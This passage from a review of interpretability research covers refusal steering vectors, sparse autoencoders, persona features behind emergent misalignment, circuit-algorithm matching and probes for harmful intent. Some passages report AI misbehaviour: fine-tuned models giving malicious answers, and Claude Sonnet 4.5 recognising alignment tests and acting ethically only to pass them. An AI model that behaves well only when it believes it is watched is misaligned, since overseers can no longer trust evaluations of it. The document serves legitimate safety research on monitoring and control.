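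They also used the same gradients to find which entries of the vectors produce the effect. A vector kept most of its effect with about 85 percent of its entries set to zero in Gemma, 88 percent in Qwen and 96 percent in Llama. The remaining entries overlapped across vectors more than expected by chance. This fits Venkatesh and Kurapath's algebra, in which vectors with the same effect can differ by a part that has no effect. The three refusal vectors seem to share a small part that produces their effect and to differ mostly in the rest.

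### What the heads pass on and where they look

An added vector can influence which tokens an attention head attends to, through its queries and keys, or what the head passes on, through its values. Almost none of the highest-scoring connections led to queries or keys. To check this, Cheng and colleagues steered the models while holding one kind of activity at its unsteered level or removing the vector's direct contribution to it. The table gives the percentage of harmless requests that the steered models still refused.

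| What the researchers blocked | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 97 | 98 |
| All changes in attention patterns | 97 | 86 | 93 |
| All changes in attention values | 43 | 1 | 51 |
| The vector's direct effect on attention values | 65 | 11 | 81 |
| The vector's direct effect on the MLPs | 71 | 47 | 38 |

On average across both sets of prompts and all three models, freezing the attention patterns reduced the steering effect by 8.83 percent, while freezing the values reduced it by 64 percent. The vector thus works mainly through the output-value part of attention and the MLPs, with little contribution from the query-key part. Attribution graphs might therefore capture most of what a refusal vector does, even though they freeze attention patterns, which is a serious limit for indirect object identification.

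Part of the explanation probably lies in how the researchers steered. They added the same vector at every token. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so wherever the head looks, it picks up one full copy of the vector, apart from differences in normalisation. Head h then adds a multiple of

(s ⊙ γ) W_h

to the residual stream, where s is the steering vector, γ holds the fixed weights of the normalisation step, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and W_h combines the head's two output-value matrices. The direction of this contribution is the same for every text. With a vector added at a single token, as function vectors are, attention would have to carry the effect to later tokens, and attention patterns could matter more.

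Cheng and colleagues call this expression a steering value vector and used it to study what individual heads do with s. They compared each head's contribution with the output directions of all the tokens in the vocabulary, a technique known as the logit lens. One of the trained vectors in Gemma looked meaningless by this test, with closest tokens that included "disambiguazione" and "httphttps". But after passing through one head in layer 16, it was close to "prohibition" and "forbidding", and the same head gave similar words for the other two vectors. Another head counteracted the steering by producing the opposite of such concepts. The researchers selected the words they display from the top 20 for each head, so these readings are only suggestive. They also did not determine what the MLPs do with the vector, although blocking its direct effect on them reduced the steering effect by 45 percent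 on average.

### How the model refuses without a vector

The circuit shows how the network responds to an added vector, but not how the model detects a harmful request and produces a refusal without steering. Explaining unsteered refusal would require knowing which components normally write to the refusal direction, and whether the components that respond to the added vector also respond to the refusal signal the model produces without steering. Shih and colleagues found that effective function vectors need not recreate natural activations, so we can't assume that steered and unsteered refusal work the same way. The difference-in-means vector for refusal has a natural size, since it equals an average difference between real activations. But Cheng and colleagues added it at every token, including many where the ordinary difference may be smaller or point in a different direction.

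An obvious next step would be to find a circuit for refusal in ordinary runs and measure its overlap with the steering circuit. Cheng and colleagues mention concurrent work by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues that starts from the unsteered model, ranking its attention heads to decide where to steer.

Two later studies provide evidence about the model's ordinary activity without tracing a circuit. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) identifies a direction in a Llama model that separates two kinds of response. Adding it raised the rate of one kind from 0 to 86 percent, and removing it from unsteered runs cut the natural rate by more than half. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The removal result suggests that the model normally relies on the direction, but it doesn't show which components write or read it.

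In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering method fixed and varied only the activations from which they built the vector. The tasks included mentioning a given object, adopting a style and refusing. Vectors taken from the last token of a prompt asking for the behaviour, just before the reply, succeeded in 47.6 percent of cases on average, compared with 19.8 percent for vectors averaged over a reply that already showed the behaviour. These figures use the best layer and strength for each type of vector.

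Ye and colleagues conclude that effective vectors capture what the model is about to do more than what it has already written. Cheng and colleagues also took their difference-in-means vectors from tokens between the request and the reply. If Ye and colleagues are right, a search for the origin of the refusal direction should focus on the components that prepare the reply at those tokens.

### Steering vectors as sums of features

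A sparse autoencoder offers another way to connect a steering vector with smaller parts. A steering vector lives in the same space as activations, so it seems natural to feed it to the autoencoder and read off the features. Earlier attempts had given mixed results. Some of the features looked irrelevant, and the vector that the autoencoder reconstructed often steered badly. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explained why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*

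An autoencoder computes its feature activations from an activation a as

f(a) = σ(W a + b)

where σ removes negative values and b is a fixed bias. Researchers train W and b on ordinary activations, which are much longer than a typical steering vector. With a short vector, W a is small and the bias dominates. Mayne and colleagues demonstrated this in Gemma 2 2B with a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They decomposed it and then decomposed a vector of zeros, which contains no information at all. Four of the five strongest features were the same. The strongest had an activation of 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zeros.

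Lengthening the vector doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary activations share a component regardless of the text, and the autoencoder's bias compensates for it. A steering vector made by subtracting one set of activations from another lacks this component, but the bias still corrects for it.

A more basic difficulty is that the autoencoder can't represent negative amounts of a feature. A steering vector is a difference, so it may contain less of some features as well as more of others. Of the features active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2 percent were more active on the prompts without the behaviour. The autoencoder gives such features an activation of zero. Worse, it may activate a different feature instead. For example, one feature was strongly active on the prompts without corrigibility, so the steering vector pointed away from it. A second feature was rarely active on any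 of the prompts but pointed in nearly the opposite direction to the first (cosine similarity −0.82). The autoencoder activated the second feature, although the more natural reading is that the vector took away the first.

Mayne and colleagues propose to decompose the activations before subtracting:

Δf = average f(a) with the behaviour − average f(a) without it

Every input to the autoencoder is then an ordinary activation, and the differences can be negative. However, the result includes the reconstruction errors of both decompositions. Researchers would also have to show that a vector rebuilt from these differences steers the model as the original does, which Mayne and colleagues left for later work.

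### Persona vectors and persona features

Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and at OpenAI took different approaches to looking for something inside the model that could explain why such narrow training has such broad effects.

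The Anthropic work, by Chen and colleagues, began with named traits, mainly evil, sycophancy and hallucination. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how the researchers prompted two open models to show or suppress a trait and took the difference in activations as a persona vector. These vectors predicted how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's personality, and steering with them could strengthen or weaken the traits.

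In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) first looked at how fine-tuning had changed the model and named the traits afterwards. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They used it to decompose activations from before and after fine-tuning, then subtracted one set of feature activations from the other, following the order Mayne and colleagues recommend. From the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, they kept the ten that best controlled misalignment when used for steering. The strongest feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they called it the toxic persona. Several others related to sarcasm.

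A researcher working from a list of traits might well have tried "evil" but would probably not have tried sarcastic advice. Finding sarcastic features with an autoencoder therefore partly answers the objection that top-down researchers only find the concepts they choose. The OpenAI team still chose the behaviour to explain, but when they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the questions designed to elicit misalignment, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features were still among the top 100.

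The features also separate behaviours that a single persona vector combines. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature produced factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behaviour matched that of any one feature. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports something similar for role-play. At three layers of the model it studied, four characters shared 34, 30 and 12 of the selected features, and they differed mainly in features for tone and particular concepts. A persona may therefore be a combination of features, and a persona vector would then be a useful summary of that combination.

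Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the autoencoder analysis in four open models and added random features as a control. They used the features' descriptions to choose about 30 promising ones per model, and about a fifth of these induced misalignment. In the three models for which they report the comparison, the chosen features produced misaligned answers in 2.2 to 4.6 percent of cases on average, compared with at most 0.2 percent for random features from the same pool. The descriptions are therefore informative about what the features do.

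Other results make it harder to say that these features explain emergent misalignment, because they suggest that a feature can strongly induce misalignment even if fine-tuning did not work through it. How much a feature changed during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly steering with it affected behaviour. In two of the models, the features that best induced misalignment did not consistently reverse it in models that fine-tuning had misaligned. In a third model, steering with one feature gave misaligned answers in 62 percent of cases, although fine-tuning had never produced more than 35 percent. Vetter and colleagues suggest that reversal works best when a feature induces misalignment by the same mechanism as the fine-tuning did.

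Beckmann and Butlin propose a mechanism they call the gateway hypothesis. Training on insecure code can't plausibly teach a model whom a villain would invite to dinner, so the paths that lead to such answers must already exist in the weights. A persona vector would determine which of these paths are open. Fine-tuning could move the model along this vector, since a small adapter can learn to add a constant vector to the residual stream, which is the same operation as steering.

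As evidence, they cite the finding that steering works in a narrow band of central layers and has almost no effect in late ones. As with function vectors, this suggests that later layers have to process the vector, but it doesn't show that the vector selects between existing paths. The method Cheng and colleagues used for refusal could help test whether it does, by comparing which connections carry a persona vector's effect on questions about medicine, politics and dinner guests. OpenAI's Wang and colleagues also think circuit-level work may be needed to understand how their features interact.

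### Breaking a concept into smaller ones

*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (Shou and Guan, 2026) divided a complex emotion, jealousy of someone more successful, into parts without looking for model components. Psychologists trace this jealousy to two main factors: the other person's superiority and the relevance of the domain to one's own identity. For example, a benchwarmer who dreams of becoming a star pitcher should envy the teammate who gets the position more than someone who joined the team only for course credits would.

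In eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, they extracted a direction for each factor from 200 pairs of short scenarios. They added a direction for the day of the week as a placebo. From each direction they then removed whatever it shared with the other two:

z = (I − P) v

where v is the original direction and P projects onto the space that the other two span. In the later layers, the reading for jealousy rose with the readings for superiority and relevance but hardly at all with the day of the week. Steering along the two factors also changed the models' ratings of jealousy in the expected direction, while the placebo had little effect. This goes further than the experiment of Zou and colleagues on risk, which only correlated readings of several concepts.

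Shou and Guan describe jealousy in these models as a linear combination in which relevance multiplies the intensity, but a linear combination adds its factors instead of multiplying them. In their rating scheme, relevance raises jealousy from 2 to 5 when the other person is superior and makes no difference otherwise. A weighted sum of relevance and superiority can't express this pattern. Their regression had no term for the product of the two factors, so it can't show that the models use relevance as a multiplier.

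Shou and Guan's study is top-down throughout, although they call it mechanistic in the title. They consider circuit analysis too fine-grained for a concept like jealousy and did not trace which components combine its two factors, superiority and relevance. They mention that other researchers have located circuits for basic emotions in particular neurons and attention heads. Looking for components that read both the superiority and the relevance directions would connect their top-down work with circuit analysis.

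*CircuitSteer* (2026) links autoencoder features in neighbouring layers into a circuit for a behaviour, then uses the circuit to build a separate steering vector for each layer. It links two features if both are active on the same text and their directions are similar enough. The researchers acknowledge that these criteria only approximate causal influence, and they base their causal claims on tests in which they changed parts of the method. Requiring similar directions may also favour the wrong links, because similar directions in neighbouring layers may just be the same signal persisting in the residual stream. A step that turns one concept into another, such as the one from Dallas to Texas, could link features with quite different directions, and the method would then leave it out.

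## Matching hypothesised algorithms to circuits in language models

A steering vector does not specify an algorithm, so even a complete circuit for one would not establish what steps the model goes through. Researchers who start from a stated algorithm can try to link it fully to the model's mechanisms by finding where the activations represent each variable and which components compute and read it. By late 2026, they had done this for parts of a few short tasks.

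### A benchmark with two tracks

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and others released in 2025, lets researchers compare methods on the same tasks. It scores methods for finding circuits separately from methods for finding variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) explains the benchmark's rules and reports on a competition that used it.

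Both tracks include indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, grade-school science questions, and multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"). The variable track also includes facts about cities. The models range from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and each is included for a task only if it gets at least 75 percent of that task right.

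In the circuit track, participants submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 percent of the model's components. The organisers compute each circuit's faithfulness with the formula that Cheng and colleagues used for steering, and summarise the results with two measures. The area under the curve of faithfulness against size is larger when circuits do the task well. The area between the curve and 1 increases with any departure from the full model, so lower is better.

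The two measures can rank circuits differently. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, one entry scored 2.43 on the first measure, meaning its circuits produced a stronger preference for the right name than the whole model does. A circuit can do this by leaving out components that make the right name less likely, such as the negative name movers. On the second measure, where lower is better, random components scored 0.75, existing gradient-based methods 0.03, and the best entries 0.02. The harder science questions leave more room for improvement, with a best score of 0.18 for Llama.

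For variables, the score is interchange intervention accuracy. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1, averaged over layers and sets of test inputs.

| Variable | Whole activation | Selected coordinates | Autoencoder features | Distributed alignment search | Best non-linear entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 53 | 68 | 64 | 75 | 84 |
| Country of a city | 47 | 53 | 50 | 58 | 70 |
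| Language of a city | 47 | 58 | 55 | 63 | 72 |
| Position of the right answer | 46 | 66 | 58 | 77 | 81 |
| Whether to carry a 1 | 35 | 47 | 38 | 54 | 53 |

The benchmark's "neurons" are selected coordinates, which can be any single numbers in an activation, including the residual stream. Distributed alignment search was the best of the original methods, though it did slightly worse than the selected coordinates on carrying in Gemma 2. Sparse autoencoder features, which are learned without information about the task, did no better than coordinates overall, so they don't seem to match researchers' variables especially well.

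The non-linear entries came from one team, which extended distributed alignment search by passing the rotated features through a non-linear function during training. The gains on cities are large, but Arad and colleagues warn that the map may have learned the variable itself, and ask for more controls. Averaging the benchmark's scores over layers adds to the problem, because Sutter and colleagues found that differences between layers vanish with flexible maps, which would raise the average. Averaging can't explain all of the improvement, since accuracy for countries also rose from 64 to 79 percent in the best layer. The entries didn't improve on carrying, so their maps evidently could not fit every variable. But a higher score there might not have been a real improvement, because the carry variable that Sutter and colleagues later found in the same model appears to be a parasite feature.

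The benchmark also doesn't require teams to connect their results from the two tracks, so a team could win both without showing that its circuit computes or reads its variable.

### What Carla believes is in the cup

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tested an algorithm with several connected variables. In its stories, two characters act without seeing each other. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The correct answer is that Carla believes the cup contains coffee, but that Bob's belief about the cup is "unknown".

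In the algorithm they propose for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the model first works with the order in which things appear, and fetches the word "coffee" only at the end:

1. Label each character, container and drink as first or second.
2. At each drink, store the labels of its character and container next to the drink's own label.
3. At the question, use the labels of Carla and the cup to find the matching entry, and retrieve the drink's label, "second".
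4. Use this label to find the second drink, and copy the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call the last two steps lookbacks. In each, the model has copied a label to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside content that the model may need later. The other, the pointer, sits at the token where the model needs that content. An attention head can then form its query from the pointer and its key from the address, and so attend to the position that holds the content.

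The most convincing experiment patches the last token before the answer. The source story reverses the order and changes the drinks, so Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. Patching the residual stream after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 test cases, so by then the activation holds the word itself. But the same patch between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which is not the correct answer to either story. The algorithm predicts this because at those layers the patch carries the label "first", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

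Prakash and colleagues traced the earlier steps in the same way. Between layers 33 and 38, swapping the activations at the two drink tokens switched the model's answer to the other drink. The labels of characters and containers appeared between layers 20 and 34, but patching them changed the answer only when the researchers froze the activations at the drink tokens. Without the freeze, the address and the pointer change together and still match, as the algorithm implies.

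If a story says that one character can see the other, the model has to update the first character's beliefs. Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for this. Patching the sentence about visibility affected the answer up to layer 23, and patching the later tokens affected it after layer 31. In between, they had to patch both to change the answer, as expected if the model was matching a pointer with an address. The model may be fetching the label of the character being watched, but stories with only two characters aren't enough to confirm this.

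Success in 80 out of 80 cases is also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 95.5 percent, by the standard binomial calculation. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that researchers usually report such scores without a margin of error, and that a score applies only to the inputs and interventions they sampled from. Here the sample contained only stories that the model had answered correctly.

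The research on lookbacks links an algorithm to locations in the model in detail. The researchers narrowed each location from a whole activation to a subspace, and the algorithm predicted answers that would have been hard to guess without it. The link to components is weaker, because the researchers inferred the roles of queries, keys and values from where patches worked and did not identify the individual heads that perform the lookbacks.

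Later studies have begun to fill this gap. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) worked mainly with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that Prakash and colleagues had also used. They found one group of attention heads in the middle layers that tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and another in later layers that retrieves the answer. These heads also contribute when a photograph is out of date, so they are not specific to minds, though the model may have further computations that are specific to beliefs. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used path patching on the related task of following objects as their state changes, and found four groups of heads responsible for much of the behaviour.

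The model can also arrive at a belief without the lookback. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) separates the place that holds a value, such as the contents of the cup, from the part that determines whether the model reports a belief or reality. It also describes a route to that place that involves no lookback. So the algorithm of Prakash and colleagues may be right for their stories but incomplete as an account of how the model handles beliefs.

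### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B adds six months to August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in ordinary arithmetic, and then converting 14 to February. It does not move halfway round a circle, as one might expect given that language models represent months in a circle. It uses the same addition for weekdays and hours.

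They first used distributed alignment search at the last token to look for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the first two with more than 95 percent accuracy. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while they could now swap the result with 100 percent accuracy. Weekdays, hours and plain sums gave a similar pattern. The circle of months did not appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25, too late for the model to use it for the addition.

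To test whether the result in layer 18 is a plain number, Feucht and colleagues patched activations between tasks. If it is, inserting the activation from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should give "February", and inserting the one from "six months after August" into a sum should give 14. The first kind of patch succeeded at least 40 percent of the time on every task, and for months about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention. The second kind gave the predicted sum in more than 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, and never gave a month. Sums of 9 and 21 stayed distinct, although both correspond to September.

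These patches are a version of the test in which Shih and colleagues changed the next operation. The same inserted value produces a number in one context and a month in another, so later layers evidently treat it as a sum and convert it if necessary. The patches also help explain some of the model's mistakes. For questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patch still recovered the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63 percent of cases.

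The model represents a sum n by its position on several circles at once. On a circle with period T, the angle is

θ_T = 2πn / T

and the periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle with period 10, for instance, gives the last digit, and the one with period 2 shows whether the number is even. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to read these angles on plain sums and then used them to steer the other tasks. Changing the sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should turn the answer from July to June, and such edits shifted the model's predictions towards the intended answers. But they had to make the circles ten times their natural size, so this result is weaker evidence than the patches, which insert values from real runs.

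They then used the subspace they had found to look for components. For each neuron in layer 18 with output vector d, they computed

ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

where the columns of R span the subspace for the sum. The ratio is 1 if the neuron writes only to this subspace and 0 if it writes nothing there. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the MLP, scored above 0.4 for plain addition. The neurons that passed the same threshold for months, weekdays and hours all came from this set, with one exception. Setting the 28 to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero left it at 86 percent.

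The neurons form separate groups, one for each period. Each neuron adds a vector to its group's circle, with a length that depends on the two inputs, and the vectors in a group sum to one that points at the correct angle. Each neuron in Llama has two sets of input weights. About 17 of the 28 neurons handle the cyclic tasks by reading one input through each set and multiplying the results. When the researchers removed just the two neurons with period 2, the model began to confuse the correct month with adjacent months.

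This procedure doesn't seem to need a carry variable, since adding angles on a circle of period 100 gives both digits at once. That fits the suspicion that the carry variable in the same model was a parasite.

This case comes closest here to a full link. It includes a stated algorithm, a location for the sum, the neurons that compute it, and evidence that later layers use it. But the link covers only the first of the algorithm's two steps. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how the model turns 14 into February, which is presumably where it goes wrong when it has the right sum but gives the wrong month. Most of the remaining loss in accuracy came from sums of two large numbers, so the threshold may also have missed neurons with long periods. The study covered only one model and forward addition, not questions such as which month is four months before July.

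### Sorting inputs to repair an algorithm

Both studies began with an algorithm that turned out to fit well. Often a search ends with an accuracy of, say, 78 percent, which doesn't show whether the algorithm is slightly wrong everywhere or right for some inputs and wrong for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by sorting the inputs:

1. Keep only inputs that the model answers correctly.
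2. Find the best available location for a variable, for instance with distributed alignment search.
3. Swap the variable between every pair of inputs in both directions. Connect two inputs if both swaps give the predicted answer, and look for large groups in which at least 98 percent of the pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, and examine what the groups have in common.

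They tried it on a GPT-2 small model that they had trained to compute

y = (A and B) or C

where A, B and C are comparisons between letters in the prompt. Starting with only the answer y as a variable, they found an early location where swaps worked 78 percent of the time. Sorting showed that the swaps worked within a group of inputs where "A and B" was false. For those inputs y equals C, so the location really held C. This suggested adding "A and B" as a variable of its own, and a second round separated A from B. They ended with the formula above and not with "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always gives the same answer. Sorting can therefore help to choose between algorithms that no behavioural test could distinguish.

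In their second example, which is relevant to belief tracking, Gemma 2 read ten statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and had to answer a question about one of them. The proposed variable was that statement's position in the list, much like the order labels of Prakash and colleagues. Only 24 percent of input pairs were connected. The algorithm worked for the first three statements and the last one, but not for those in between. A classifier based on autoencoder features picked out a set of new inputs on which swaps were 98 percent accurate. The belief stories of Prakash and colleagues contained only two characters, so the algorithm proposed there may have the same limit in longer stories, although the model and task here were different.

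The third example, on the language spoken in a city, shows a danger of the method. Accuracy was 14.3 percent overall but about 98 percent within groups made up mostly of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Swaps between cities that share a language shouldn't change the answer, so they hardly test the location. Li and colleagues rightly read the result as a failure to find a general language variable. Researchers run the same risk whenever they restrict an algorithm to the inputs on which it works, and they should check that the variable still varies within the group.

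People have to supply the task and a first guess at the algorithm, and Li and colleagues tested the method mostly on algorithms with a single variable. With several interacting variables, errors could leave no large group of inputs on which an algorithm works.

### Narrowing the search for a location

Distributed alignment search must learn a separate rotation for every layer and subspace size a researcher wants to consider. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) reduces this computation by first comparing effects. It swaps each variable in the algorithm and records how the output changes over many pairs of inputs, and does the same for each candidate location in the network. A variable and a location that produce similar changes are likely to correspond.

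The method matches the two lists using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for moving a quantity from one set of points to another with the lowest total penalty. Each variable has a fixed amount to distribute, and the penalty for sending it to a location increases with the difference between their effects. A version for large searches lets irrelevant locations receive almost nothing. The method first selects a layer, then either repeats the matching among smaller parts of that layer or switches to distributed alignment search.

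On the benchmark's multiple-choice questions in Gemma 2, the algorithm has two variables, the position of the right answer and its letter:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search in all layers | 89.6 | 510 |
| Distributed alignment search in layers chosen by PLOT | 87.5 | 25 |
| PLOT alone, in two stages | 86.1 | 68 |

Saving about 95 percent of the time matters for algorithms with many variables, but it doesn't make a match better evidence. In the one run for which Chang and colleagues report locations, the full search placed the answer's letter in layer 20 and the guided search placed it in layer 24, with almost equal average accuracy. PLOT used alone can move an activation by more or less than the natural difference between two inputs, so its successes need the same checks as steering.

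PLOT does not trace what writes to or reads from a location. Chang and colleagues suggest applying it to the nodes of attribution graphs, which would match the variables of an algorithm directly to parts of a circuit. If that worked, it could replace some of the grouping that researchers now do by hand.

### Which tasks researchers have covered

All these tasks are short and have one correct answer, usually a single word or number. Researchers can write down a candidate algorithm in advance and use it to predict exactly what the model should output after each swap. They can also generate thousands of inputs that differ in one variable at a time. Most methods in this section depend on these conditions.

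Open-ended traits such as honesty meet few of these conditions, since an honest answer can take many forms and no accepted algorithm produces one. Prakash and colleagues made belief tracking, which might seem almost as open-ended, manageable by using fixed story templates and one-word answers. The heads that Sahin and colleagues found suggest that part of what looks like reasoning about minds is a more general comparison between a record and the present state.

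A researcher could study honesty similarly, with a narrow task. In the earlier example of the student with a D-, one variable might hold the true grade, another whether there is a reason to hide it, and a third the grade the model will report. The researcher could then predict the answer after each swap and look for the heads and neurons that combine the first two variables into the third. Success would explain how the model lies about grades, but it would take separate tests to show whether the model uses the same components when it flatters a user or conceals a mistake in its code.

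## Does linking the two levels improve monitoring and control?

Feucht and colleagues needed a long series of experiments to link 28 neurons to one step in how a model adds months. Whether such work is worthwhile depends on whether a researcher wants to detect a state, such as harmful intent behind a user's request, to change a model's behaviour, or to explain it. Probes already detect states and steering vectors already change behaviour without any account of the circuit, so linking the levels would help with those two aims only if it added something to these methods.

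### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In late 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should judge methods by what they achieve on measurable tasks. The team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely and was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. It now starts with a goal, or "North Star", that would be a meaningful step towards making advanced AI go well, and picks a "proxy task" to measure progress towards that goal on today's models. It also recommends prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning before trying anything more complicated, an approach it calls "method minimalism".

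The Google DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 percent of cases on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but only because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The team concludes that a very incomplete understanding of a model can be enough for useful work.

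At about the same time, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which defended the aim of fully understanding networks. Gao argues that very different internal processes can produce the same behaviour, for instance in a model that may be scheming. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that advanced AI will probably look very different from current models, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to get a warning before it fails.

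As evidence of progress, Gao points to models that OpenAI trained from scratch to have sparse connections. Their circuits need only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for behaviours roughly as complex as indirect object identification, while the GPT-2 small circuit has 26 heads of 64 channels each. But nobody has done this for an existing large model, and Gao admits that every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures of interpretability. One reader of the essay replied that a person can't hold all of a model's detail in mind, and that heads which compensate for damage or work against the right answer make even approximate guarantees hard to get.

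The two sides disagree mainly over how to measure progress. Gao would track how faithful circuits are and how well people can explain features, while Google DeepMind wants to see improvement on a task defined without reference to interpretability. Its researchers regret spending much of 2024 on making autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, because they couldn't tell how much a smaller error mattered. The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest, since Google DeepMind does not want ambitious work to stop and accepts a successful prediction about a model as a proxy task.

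### Detecting a state

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported one of the experiments behind Google DeepMind's decision to give autoencoders lower priority. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests with jailbreaks (text added to get round the model's refusals). They expected classifiers that use only a few autoencoder features to do best in new conditions, because those classifiers should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

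They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. To make the test harder, they included harmless requests that look harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters. An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream still scored 0.999, where 1 means that it ranks every harmful request above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. A classifier with a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A classifier with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the test data.

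The autoencoder seems to lose some of the relevant information. In the new conditions, a linear probe that Smith and colleagues trained on the autoencoder's full reconstruction of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than a probe on the original activations. On familiar test data the gap was less than 0.003, so testing on that data alone would have missed most of the problem.

Autoencoder features did help reveal a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, which led Smith and colleagues to notice that only their harmless examples contained questions. A linear probe might have learned to treat questions as harmless. They removed this and similar differences from the data before training, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's success. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simple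 methods can find such flaws about as well, and that adding autoencoder features to a set of standard classifiers does not consistently improve performance.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection more broadly, with 500 concepts at each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. The tests included difficult negative examples that used a word related to the concept in a different sense. Simple methods such as the difference in means did best, and autoencoders were not competitive, even though the concepts came from the autoencoders' own feature lists.

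*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) suggests that linear probes are less safe to rely on when models store concepts in superposition. It tests them on new combinations of familiar concepts. Suppose the training data contains concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. A linear probe can fit the training data well and still fail badly on the new combination, because squeezing many concepts into few dimensions can make a straight boundary curved. Autoencoders also fail in this setting. Smith and colleagues changed the datasets and jailbreaks, but a deployed monitor could also encounter combinations of concepts that no test had covered.

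So far, detection has not required a link between levels. But the experiments compare probes with autoencoder features, not with monitors built from a known circuit, so knowing the circuit might still help.

### Changing behaviour

For steering, Wu and colleagues had each model answer everyday instructions while they pushed it towards a concept. Another language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

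score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The overall score is zero if any of the three scores is zero, so an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question gets zero.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Steering with the difference in means did worse, and steering with autoencoder features did worse still. Among the methods that edit activations, only a new one came close to prompting and fine-tuning. It learns a single direction from labelled examples and trains that direction for detection and steering at the same time.

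Two studies from May 2026 change this ranking. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the earlier comparison used badly labelled autoencoder features. They matched features to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. The features then did nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, though still not as well as prompting. But they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, after removing features that seemed unlikely to steer well. This shows that some autoencoder features steer well, but someone who needs a particular concept may not find a good feature for it.

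*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains an activation edit to imitate what a prompt does. At layer 20 of both Gemma models, the edit beat prompting and LoRA and set a new record on the benchmark. It scored higher because the answers included the concept more reliably, but in the smaller model they also became noticeably less relevant to the question.

None of these methods uses a circuit, and the latest improvement came from top-down work on how prompts change activations. Prompting is also not always an option. Telling a model that it is not being tested will probably not work if the model has already detected signs of a test, which may be why steering was so useful for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

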